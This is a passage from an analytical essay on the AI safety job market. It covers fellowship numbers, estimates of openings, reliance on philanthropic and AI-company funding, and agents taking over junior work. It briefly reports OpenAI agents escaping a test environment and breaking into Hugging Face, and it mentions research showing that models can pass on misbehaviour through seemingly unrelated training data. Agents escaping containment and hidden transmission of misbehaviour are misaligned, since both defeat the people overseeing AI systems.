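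The growth rates are less reliable than the headcounts. McAleese recorded a founding date and a single staff figure for each organisation, so his growth curve shows Anthropic with 40 safety researchers in every year since 2021. The curve rises when new organisations are founded but misses growth at existing ones. The missed growth could be large, since Anthropic went from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to around 3,000 by May 2026, according to a company profile by Palazzolo (2026). McAleese's technical headcounts, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26% a year. His non-technical headcounts imply 71%, though he may just have found more organisations the second time.

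### About 390 openings a year

These figures give a rough estimate of 390 openings. At 21% growth, 600 technical staff become 726, which adds 126 posts. At 30% growth, 500 non-technical staff become 650, which adds 150. If 10% of the 1,100 leave each year, employers must also replace 110 people, bringing the total to 386.

The 10% departure rate is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured how many people leave the field each year. Doubling it would add only 110 openings. The table shows that the field's size and growth rate matter more.

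| Assumption | Staff (FTE) | Openings a year | Fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count and growth rates | 1,100 | 390 | 5 to 6 |
| The same, one year later | 1,380 | 490 | 4 to 5 |
| Growth twice as fast | 1,100 | 660 | 3 to 4 |
| A field of 3,000 people, same rates | 3,000 | 1,050 | about 2 |
| McAleese's count, no growth | 1,100 | 110 | 18 to 23 |

The row for 3,000 people uses a broader definition of the field. *Safety Research & Resources* reports that 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "several thousand", including researchers at the large companies and in universities. Using Olson's figures for company staff raises McAleese's total by about 270, too few to change the result much. At the same rates of growth and departure, the field would need 6,000 or 7,000 people for openings to match the number of fellows.

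A separate estimate based on job advertisements is close to the one for a field of 3,000. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) mentions more than 300 AI safety roles on the 80,000 Hours job board. If a typical role stays on the board for three months, employers advertise about 1,200 a year, or one for every two fellows.

Prospects for technical fellows may be worse than these totals imply. McAleese's figures yield only 186 technical openings a year, 126 of them new posts and 60 replacements. Former fellows will not fill every opening, because companies also hire experienced engineers and governments hire civil servants.

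But the calculation assumes that everyone who finishes a fellowship immediately looks for a job in AI safety. Many don't, since a student on a part-time programme may have two years of a degree left, and a fellow may take a second fellowship. If only half were looking, a field of 3,000 people could employ nearly all of them as long as it grew by a quarter each year. If McAleese's smaller count of the field is closer to the truth, about three people would still be looking for each opening.

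### Why most past fellows are still in the field

Most fellows from earlier years have apparently stayed in the field, although most should have left if fellows outnumber openings this heavily. Zurek reports MATS's figure that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. She also cites a compilation covering several technical and governance fellowships that found about 80%, though its compiler gave several reasons why the number might not be reliable.

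Earlier placement rates were high largely because cohorts were small. Pivotal had 15 places in 2024, so 12 jobs were enough to keep 80% of its fellows in the field. Keeping 80% of the field's 2026 fellows would take 1,600 to 2,000 jobs, more than all the jobs in McAleese's count. In physics, too, good placement rates were a poor predictor of later ones.

The undercount of staff helps as well, because some former fellows work in companies and universities that McAleese missed or counted only in part.

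Other fellows are still in the field because they have not yet had to find an employer. Most MATS fellows go on to a funded extension, and Pivotal Research accepted about 90% of its last cohort's requests for extensions of up to six months. Fellows on an extension or a second fellowship are doing AI safety work. But extensions can hide a shortage of jobs, as physics departments' "holding patterns" did around 1970. In alignment, a shortage would probably stay hidden for about a year.

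Retention is also likely to vary between programmes. People who move to Berkeley for five months have usually decided to change careers, while those doing a remote, part-time project may be trying out the subject. MATS's prestige probably also helps its alumni find work. Zurek doubts that retention across all the later-stage fellowships is significantly above 80%, and thinks it could be lower for several reasons, particularly at short or remote programmes.

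Surveys of former fellows tend to over-represent those who have done well. MATS (2026) received 123 replies to an alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025. In the cohorts it reports separately, 83% to 100% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, but no cohort had more than 20 respondents. The accompanying summary gives a lower range, 50% to more than 80%. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound.

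This bias can be large. Suppose 120 of a programme's 400 alumni answer a survey, and 95% of them are still in the field. If only 60% of the other 280 are still in the field, the true share for all alumni is about 70%.

A retention rate near 80% is believable for MATS fellows who took part before 2025, but it isn't a safe assumption for everyone finishing a programme in 2026.

### Too few seniors, and juniors nobody can supervise

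In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire. They described a shortage of senior researchers and more talented juniors than organisations could absorb. Organisations often had the money to grow but hesitated because a senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work suffers. At some larger organisations, teams had room for more people but lacked the bureaucratic approval to hire them.

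Suppose two senior researchers can each supervise four juniors and already do so. If a donor offers to pay for four more juniors, the team can't use the money well until it finds a third senior researcher. It may then advertise a senior post for months while rejecting hundreds of juniors. The team would be right to report a talent shortage even while the applicants were right to say there are no jobs.

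According to Teichman, this makes employers extremely selective. They look for people who can work with little supervision, and they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. Fellowships help by giving a mentor several months to observe someone. But some employers found three-month projects too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people.

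AI tools are adding to the preference for experience. The interviewees found that senior engineers used AI coding agents far more effectively because they could recognise and correct badly designed code, which juniors often accepted. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. At the time, most technical employers still preferred what MATS calls "iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. But a majority expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, the field could repeat the cobweb problem with skills instead of numbers, as programmes train people in the skills employers used to want.

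MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations itself, and fewer of the interviews covered governance. A reader asked how well its similar 2024 report had predicted employers' needs, and was told that MATS had not specifically checked.

Advertised jobs show a similar pattern. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The median minimum experience required was four years, though only 11 roles stated a minimum. The sample is small, and organisations often fill posts without advertising them, so these proportions may not hold across the field. Anthropic's public job board had a similar share of early-career roles,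 although most of its jobs aren't in safety.

The survey Barnes describes sounds more encouraging. He and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours heard from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Several thought that, outside technical AI research, someone with talent or one to three years' experience in a relevant skill could learn enough about the field from a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get a job. Most fellowships train people for technical AI research, so this advice is compatible with what MATS heard.

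The shortage of senior staff also makes alignment's short training lag less reassuring. A fellowship can prepare a programmer for a junior research job in months, but becoming an experienced supervisor takes longer. If organisations can't take on juniors now, fewer people will have the experience to supervise others in five years. Zurek identifies research managers, who help scientists plan and finish projects, as a partial remedy. They are particularly hard to find, but they need not be outstanding researchers themselves.

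### Who reports a talent shortage

Most public claims of a talent shortage come from organisations that train, advise or fund newcomers. MATS calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges in an advertisement for its fellowship, and its report on the 23 interviews ends with a request for donations. 80,000 Hours helps people move into careers in AI risk. Zurek writes that her review of the evidence relies heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the training. She also went through the Astra fellowship.

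The claims may still be true. These organisations talk to employers constantly and probably know more about hiring than anyone else. MATS had no obvious interest in reporting that employers struggle to absorb juniors, which makes that finding more credible. But a well-informed organisation can still have a stake in what it reports, as the American Institute of Physics did in 1957, when its director saw Sputnik as an opportunity.

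Reports of a shortage also depend on what is measured. In the MATS interviews and the 80,000 Hours survey, leaders said whom they wanted and found hard to hire. Neither study counted vacancies or applied Blank and Stigler's wage test. An employer can sincerely complain of a shortage while turning away 97% of applicants, if almost none of them has the experience the job requires.

The shortages employers describe are also quite specific. Barnes found that the hardest people to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. Zurek adds information security specialists, senior operations staff and grantmakers, and notes that few programmes train people for AI security. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that the field trains too many researchers compared with the other people it needs. Admitting more junior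 researchers in response to a general "talent shortage" will do little for an organisation that needs a head of operations.

A general claim of shortage can be badly misleading for an individual. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2 December 2026) describes several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short-term AI safety research posts. This is only one applicant's experience, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field simply needs more people.

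### The case that demand is still unmet

Some people in the field would reply that jobs are scarce because too few people have set up organisations, so counting existing jobs is the wrong way to measure demand. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026), a July advertisement from an AI governance research institute, argues that there is more important work than organisations to do it, and more funding for ambitious projects than ever. It offers would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding.

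There is decent evidence that shortages in other roles limit the number of junior jobs. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of them say they leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them. Similarly, the lack of a head of operations can prevent an organisation from hiring several researchers. Removing these obstacles would create junior jobs without more money, an option physics departments did not have in 1970.

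Training can also create jobs, because some graduates start organisations that hire others. MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni founded AI safety organisations. If twelve fellows from a cohort of 120 set up six organisations, and each organisation hired ten people, that would create 60 jobs, enough for half the cohort. But the founders would need money and experienced staff, and new organisations often fail. Zurek estimates that only a few tens of AI safety organisations are founded each year, and that perhaps just a few of these have much impact.

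This is less circular than the growth of physics departments that Gruner described, because AI safety organisations usually exist to do research or influence policy. But former fellows also become mentors, research managers and founders of new training programmes, and those jobs depend on continued growth in training.

Fellows also do useful research before anyone hires them. Anthropic describes a project in which its fellows found that a model can pass on a preference for owls, or a tendency to misbehave, through training data that appears unrelated to either. Such a result may make a fellowship worth its cost even if the fellow then takes a job elsewhere, but it doesn't give the fellow a career in the field.

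The disagreement is largely about whether demand means useful work that nobody is doing or paid, supervised posts. The undone work could probably occupy far more people than the present workforce, but there are too few posts for the junior researchers now finishing fellowships, unless the field is several times larger than McAleese's count or most fellows aren't looking for work. Smyth's listeners in 1950 could also think of plenty of useful work for physicists, but the number of paid posts determined what happened to the class of 1970.

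Some programmes have begun to recruit more experienced people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists two that appeared by early November: an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If even a modest number of their participants stay and supervise others, they could improve junior researchers' prospects more than another cohort of juniors would.

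## What could cut the funding or the demand for alignment researchers?

By McAleese's figures, AI safety organisations have about 390 openings a year at recent growth rates, and would have 110 if they stopped growing. Philanthropists and AI companies fund most of that growth, and governments fund some. Any of them could cut back, and a fall in the value of AI companies could make several do so at once. Employers could also keep their budgets but spend them on AI agents instead of junior staff.

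### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) said the two organisations supplied "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is small compared with other causes. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at $220 million, probably because it uses a stricter definition of AI safety.

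Coefficient has funded almost every stage of the pipeline, including BlueDot Impact's courses, MATS, career changers, and Redwood Research, which supplies mentors to MATS. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without donations from Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If Coefficient spent less, training places and jobs would therefore shrink together. That would be better than what happened in physics, where universities kept awarding doctorates for years after jobs became scarce, but it would not help fellows who had just finished.

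Coefficient could cut its funding for alignment research even if it hadn't lost any money. Good Ventures already declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and what it is willing to fund has changed over time. Coefficient also admits that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. A smaller donor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already funding some of that research. Because there are so few large funders, a misjudgement by one of them can hold back hiring across the field.

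Many of Coefficient's top grantees want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their income. Coefficient points out that a dollar from another donor can then allow a grantee to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures, but the same limit magnifies losses. Suppose an organisation receives $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from others, and accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures. If the other donors withdraw $1 million, the organisation also has to give up $1 million from Good Ventures, and its budget halves. In practice, it would probably relax the limit before laying off half its staff.

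### The new money from AI shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at that price. Anthropic also matches shares that its employees donate, and about half of employees take part (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*). *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that the new fund, staff pledges and company matches could add $156 billion to the founders' gifts.

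The other large holding belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026), of the payments company Stripe, valued that stake at about $220 billion in May. Ransohoff also estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American giving.

Very little of this money is certain to reach alignment research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. Its example of what the new fund might pay for is helping workers displaced by AI.

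Even a very rich funder can lose interest in alignment. The OpenAI Foundation expects to spend at least $1 billion in a year across all its programmes (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*), but only part of that is for "AI resilience", which covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, says the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. An equal split among the four areas would give model safety about $33 million, less than Coefficient awarded to Redwood Research in a single grant in November 2025. Zaremba also writes that OpenAI's early team saw technical alignment as the main problem, but that he and his colleagues now consider it only one part.

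Donors may also give slowly. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) cautions against relying on Ransohoff's numbers, given the record of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Some employers will refuse money from the AI industry. The evaluator METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Critics quoted in the article expect donors from the industry to avoid groups that want to slow it down. Alignment research is less likely than campaigning to lose funding this way, since companies can use the results.

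### Why a fall in AI shares would cut safety budgets

A donor who gives away a tenth of a shareholding each year will give half as much if the share price halves. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $88.91 on the second, according to Zinner (*Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026) and Faisal. The drop took about $11 billion off the value of the founders' pledge, or 50 times what Chuzeville estimates philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2025. The loss was only on paper, and the shares were still above their offer price. But it shows how small the field's funding is compared with the fortunes it may come to depend on.

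These fortunes grew very quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion in spring 2023 and $350 billion in January 2026 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Expectations have recently fallen a little. *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic listed at a valuation below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had reduced its own target to $1.25 trillion.

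The technology news site TNW argues in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink just as the case for checking them gets stronger. Whether the case gets stronger depends on why the shares fall. A serious accident caused by a model would make the need for safety research more obvious, while a stall in AI progress might make it less urgent.

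Donors can weaken the link between share prices and salaries by selling early and diversifying, or by basing their giving on the average value of their shares over several years. Suppose a foundation spends 10% of the average value of its shares over the past three years. If the price falls by 60% and stays there, the foundation's budget drops by 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. The eventual cut is just as deep, but programmes have time to admit fewer people. Selling early would protect programmes better. Before the listing, though, buyers reportedly struggled to find Anthropic employees willing to sell, because many thought the company would become even more valuable.

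### A 31-fold rise in capital and a 4.2-fold rise in spending

Chuzeville built a spreadsheet model in July 2026 to estimate how much of the new wealth could reach AI safety and how much the field could use well. The model starts with the value of the donors' holdings, then assumes when they can sell, what proportion they pay out each year and how much of that goes to AI safety. It caps spending at a separate estimate of how much the field's organisations can responsibly use. The table shows the main results.

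| Year | Philanthropic money available for AI safety | Amount the field can use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22 billion | – |
| 2027 | $0.41 billion | – |
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 2033 | about $6.84 billion | at least $6.84 billion |
| 2035 | about $6.84 billion | $14.86 billion |

The money available in 2028 is 31 times the 2025 level, but the amount the field can use is only 4.2 times that level. From 2028 to 2032, about $20 billion goes unspent. Donors would have to hold it back, release it in stages or spend it on training people and building organisations.

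The $6.84 billion comes from only two sources. The OpenAI Foundation, with a modelled stake of $221.5 billion, provides $3.17 billion a year, and Anthropic's founders, with $78.3 billion, provide $3.68 billion. Chuzeville therefore assumes that the founders spend about 4.7% of their pool on AI safety every year and the foundation about 1.4%. The founders have not promised to spend that much. If they spent at the foundation's rate, the annual total would be about $4.3 billion.

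Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast. His base case assumes that the holdings behind both sources become easy to sell in 2028, but Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so some of the money may arrive earlier, when the field can absorb even less. At the offer price, the founders' pledge was also worth 43% more than the founders' pool in his model.

The estimate of capacity looks optimistic because it has capacity growing by nearly 50% a year between 2028 and 2035, much faster than McAleese's estimates of recent staff growth. If capacity grew by 30% a year, the higher of his two rates, from 2028, the field could not use $6.84 billion until about 2036. But spending can grow faster than staff numbers, since organisations can buy more computing, so this comparison only suggests that the wait could be longer than estimated.

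The backlog would protect the field from a fall in share prices for several years. In the 2028 figures, available money could drop by more than 85% and still cover everything organisations could use. If donors were willing to spend that much, a moderate market fall needn't cause any layoffs.

In the model, the danger begins in 2033, when capacity catches up with the money, which does not grow after that. If staff numbers had been growing by 50% a year and 10% of staff left annually, the end of that growth would cut hiring by 83%, even if no donor reduced a grant. By 2035 the field would have the people and organisations to use more than twice the money available. Chuzeville describes this as a reversal of the bottleneck, but someone finishing a fellowship in 2034 would face a job market much like the one new scientists faced in 1970.

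How donors spend the backlog will affect the size of that problem. The Counterfactual, a newsletter, says most plans for the new money begin with expanding fellowships such as MATS and Pivotal and giving more to existing research organisations, and argues that this will not be enough. Fellowships are attractive because they can take more people within months, whereas a new research organisation needs experienced leaders. But if donors expand fellowships first, graduates will outnumber jobs even with billions of dollars unspent.

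### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost one large donor suddenly. The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. By its own count, the fund had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments by the end of June 2022, for AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned.

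Organisations did not receive promised grants they had planned around, and FTX's bankruptcy estate demanded the return of some money already paid. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to pay back nearly $27 million. Grantees therefore risked having to repay past grants. Physicists did not face that risk in 1970, when the Pentagon cut only future research budgets.

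The field still grew after the loss because other donors, particularly Open Philanthropy, kept giving. McAleese's estimate of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025. If Open Philanthropy had failed instead, few donors could have replaced it.

Anthropic's wealth is safer in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that creditors would have no grounds to reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. But a collapse could still prevent future gifts. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. If two holdings of AI shares supply most of AI safety's money, as in Chuzeville's model, the field will have more funders than it had in 2022 but will still depend on one industry.

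### What companies will pay for

AI companies can create or close a safety team much faster than a university can close a department. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. Safety work at OpenAI continued, and Olson later counted roughly 200 safety staff there. A team's closure may be a bad sign about a company's priorities, but it is a poor measure of how many safety staff the company employs.

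Anthropic's reason for keeping safety research in-house suggests that the most secure work is research that makes models more reliable and easier to sell, which a company will probably keep paying for even in a bad year. It has less reason to fund research on risks from systems that don't exist yet. Around 1970, Pentagon auditors similarly favoured research with a definite military use. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported critics' view that the stock market listing would test Anthropic's commitment to safety. Researchers at other companies have faced commercial pressure for longer.

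Even if companies hire more safety staff, former fellows may not get the jobs. MATS found that the largest AI companies separate safety research from the engineering needed to put safeguards into their products. They mostly fill the engineering posts with existing employees, because the work requires years of experience with large software systems.

Political pressure could increase demand. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments are voluntary, and several of the companies already had safety teams, so there may be few new posts. Auditors will also need people who can check security and internal controls, many of whom will come from accounting or cybersecurity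 rather than alignment. Standards that require companies to test how their models behave would help alignment researchers most.

Outside scrutiny has so far relied partly on philanthropy. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at the company, according to TNW. Redwood's income came largely from Coefficient. The incident created an obvious need for independent researchers but did not by itself fund their salaries. Companies that pay for audits would fund such salaries, but auditors who depend on a few large clients may find it hard to criticise those clients.

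Joint funding by the companies has been modest. The AI Safety Fund, supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, had a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The institute that first managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

### Governments as a small employer

The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for nearly all academic physics in the early 1950s, so a change of policy in Washington could disrupt the whole profession. No government has that much influence over alignment research. If one closed its AI institute, it would hurt the staff but probably not change the job market much.

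The UK AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers through The Alignment Project, a fund it created that is worth more than £27 million, according to *OpenAI Strengthening Global AI Safety Infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, as Business Today (2026) also reported. Even a government fund therefore depends partly on how well an AI company does.

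Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, says that the British institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the European Union's AI Office need outside expertise even for their basic duties. It also warns that governments could dismantle these institutions, and it made grants in early 2026 partly to make them more durable. For now, keeping staff seems to be a more immediate problem than a lack of jobs. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that the American and British institutes struggle with retention.

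Governments could still steady the job market, because their budgets don't depend directly on AI share prices. But they would have to hire when companies and donors were cutting back, which is often when tax revenue is also falling. In 1970 the US government instead reduced support for physics as other employers stopped hiring.

### AI agents and junior researchers

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. Results from 2026 make the lower end of that range plausible. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

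A junior researcher's week contains many tasks of that length, such as fixing an experiment or plotting its results. But finishing half of these tasks is less than half the job, because someone still has to choose the tasks and notice which results are wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the finding fits employers' prediction to MATS that judgement would keep its value longer than the ability to run experiments.

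AI agents can cost more than junior researchers. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 in a month of 21 working days, while a MATS fellow's stipend is $6,400 a month. At that level of use, a nonprofit could not afford to replace its junior researchers with agents unless the agents achieved far more. However, OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and the cost of a given task may fall quickly.

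Whether automation reduces the total number of jobs depends partly on how much time senior researchers have to supervise. Suppose a senior researcher supervises four juniors, and AI agents take over half of the juniors' work. The team could do the same research with two juniors, or twice as much with four. It will keep all four only if the senior researcher has time to check twice as many results. Experienced supervisors are already the scarcest people in the field, so many teams may keep only two.

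AI agents compete most directly for the job of the low-paid, youngest member of an existing team. Physicists didn't face this problem in 1970, when a new PhD could still find work in that role. Losing these junior positions would also worsen the shortage of senior researchers in later years.

### Which shocks resemble 1970

The closest parallel to the physics bust is a plateau in funding after several years of rapid growth. It requires no scandal or market crash, and Chuzeville's figures show how it could happen even in a very well-funded field. As in physics, it would be easy to overlook while organisations were still expanding.

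A crash in AI shares would also resemble 1970 by affecting most employers at once. Companies would cut costs as donors' wealth shrank, so a researcher who lost a grant could not count on finding a company job. The crash might even be harder to escape than the physics bust. Thousands of physicists moved into engineering and computing, which did not depend on the same research budgets, but many alignment researchers would look first to the AI industry, which would be laying people off too. Anthropic's cash offers some protection, since the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, according to Zinner, and it would still have that money if the share price later fell.

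Automation and a crash are less likely to happen together. If agents can do most of a junior researcher's work, AI companies will probably be very valuable and their founders will have more to donate. If AI progress disappoints investors, junior researchers will face less competition from agents but have fewer funders. The exception is a price war that makes capable agents so cheap that the companies selling them earn little profit. Junior researchers would then face both automation and a shortage of donations, a combination that neither the Pentagon's cuts nor the failure of FTX produced.

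## How stable are the careers that begin with a fellowship?

People who finish a fellowship soon need another source of income, even if no donor cuts a grant and no company closes a team. They can apply for an extension, a job, a grant for independent research or a second fellowship, or leave the field.

### From the fellowship to the next contract

The MATS cohort that starts on 19 January 2027 finishes on 10 April. According to MATS, more than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one. A fellow with the longest extension would have an income until about April 2028, 15 months after starting. The table compares these terms with those of some other positions.

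| Position | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month |
| LASR Labs fellowship | 13 weeks | £11,000 in total |
| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | $3,850 a week |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months | $7,680 a month |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | salary of $155,000–$285,000 |

Anthropic's fellows earn about $16,700 a month, more than twice the stipend for a MATS extension, but only for four months. OpenAI's fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). It pays a monthly stipend but gives fellows no access to the company's internal systems, so it probably does little to prepare them for engineering jobs there.

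Fellows' careers after an extension are less clear. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. This means 78% of respondents were still in the field, but more than a third of that group had no employer.

Some respondents found short-term grants and independent research hard. One wrote, after years of applying for AI safety jobs, that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me". Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said connections made at MATS had helped a great deal. Other respondents were doing well. Fifty-four percent had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

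A later MATS survey, from 2025, suggests that outside funding was common among earlier alumni. In cohorts 4.0 to 6.1, 33 of 43 respondents had received funding since the programme, compared with 16 of 63 in the next four cohorts. Recent fellows had had less time to apply, and MATS treated a missing answer as no funding, so the difference doesn't show that grants had become harder to get.

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security, slightly below its earlier figure of 80% for pre-2025 alumni. Some of the 2025 fellows may have been between positions.

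### Second fellowships

Chris Clay, whose estimate of retention Zurek treats cautiously, examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. He found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of all the fellows, 12.4% had done one before and 11.1% afterwards, including a few who had done both.

The rates differed between programmes. Of the 84 profiles from ERA, which runs technical and governance fellowships, 20.2% listed a later fellowship and 9.5% an earlier one. At MATS the pattern was reversed: 6.9% had done another fellowship afterwards and 15.1% had done one before. Talos Network, which prepares people for AI policy work in Europe, had the highest overall rate among the larger programmes, at 32.3%. (The rate at IAPS, an AI policy institute, was 33.3%, but that was four people out of twelve.)

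Clay chose programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job, so he was surprised that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship. He doubted this was efficient. A returning fellow takes a place and a mentor's time that could have gone to a newcomer. If the rate in his data held for MATS, about 18 of the 120 places in a cohort would go to people who had already done a fellowship elsewhere.

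Some second fellowships look more like ordinary career progression, much as students may do several internships before they graduate. Clay counted 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, the part-time, unpaid programme. Someone who tries research in the evenings through SPAR and then does it full-time at MATS in Berkeley is progressing. A person who moves from ERA to GovAI's fellowship, another common combination, may want a different mentor or subject. But some people probably take a second fellowship mainly because the first stipend has run out, and LinkedIn profiles don't show people's reasons for moving.

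Relying on LinkedIn also makes the rates uncertain. Clay estimated that he had found between a third and a half of all alumni. People tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, and current fellows haven't had time to do another, so he probably missed some repeat fellowships. But people who leave AI safety may delete their fellowships, which would over-represent those who stayed, who are more likely to have done several.

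In *The writing on the wall*, the biomedical researcher Bourne (2013) described American postdocs as being in a "holding tank", with plenty of talent but few career opportunities. Second fellowships in alignment are much too rare for that description to fit. Fellowship extensions fit it better, although they also give people time to finish a paper that could get them a job.

### The cost of applying

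Fellows on short contracts have to plan their next application almost immediately. MATS will open applications for its summer 2027 cohort on 17 December 2026, a month before its winter fellows arrive. The summer programme starts on 1 June, so a winter fellow who joined it without first getting an extension would go seven weeks without a stipend.

MATS advises applicants to set aside a few hours for the first form. Those who reach the coding assessment need another three to five hours, and mentors may add their own interviews and tests. If each of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 spent three hours on the form, the total was about 6,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. MATS lets returning applicants reuse some answers, and it routinely accepts people who have applied many times.

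The applicant who spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application also recorded the time spent applying to six other programmes. The total was about 60 hours and led to three offers, a very good result by the standards of the field. Waiting for a decision can be a greater burden than filling in the forms. OpenAI closed applications for its fellowship on 3 May 2026 and promised decisions by 25 July, almost 12 weeks later.

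People moving from established careers also face long hiring processes. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Many of the 18 had volunteered after reading an earlier article about problems with the talent pipeline, so they may have been more frustrated than most. But employers also described a crowded field, and one had received 670 applications for a single post.

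*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes how a freelancer treated paid work as a side project for six months. The freelancer was hopeful about finding paid work in AI safety soon, but doubted that many others would get that far.

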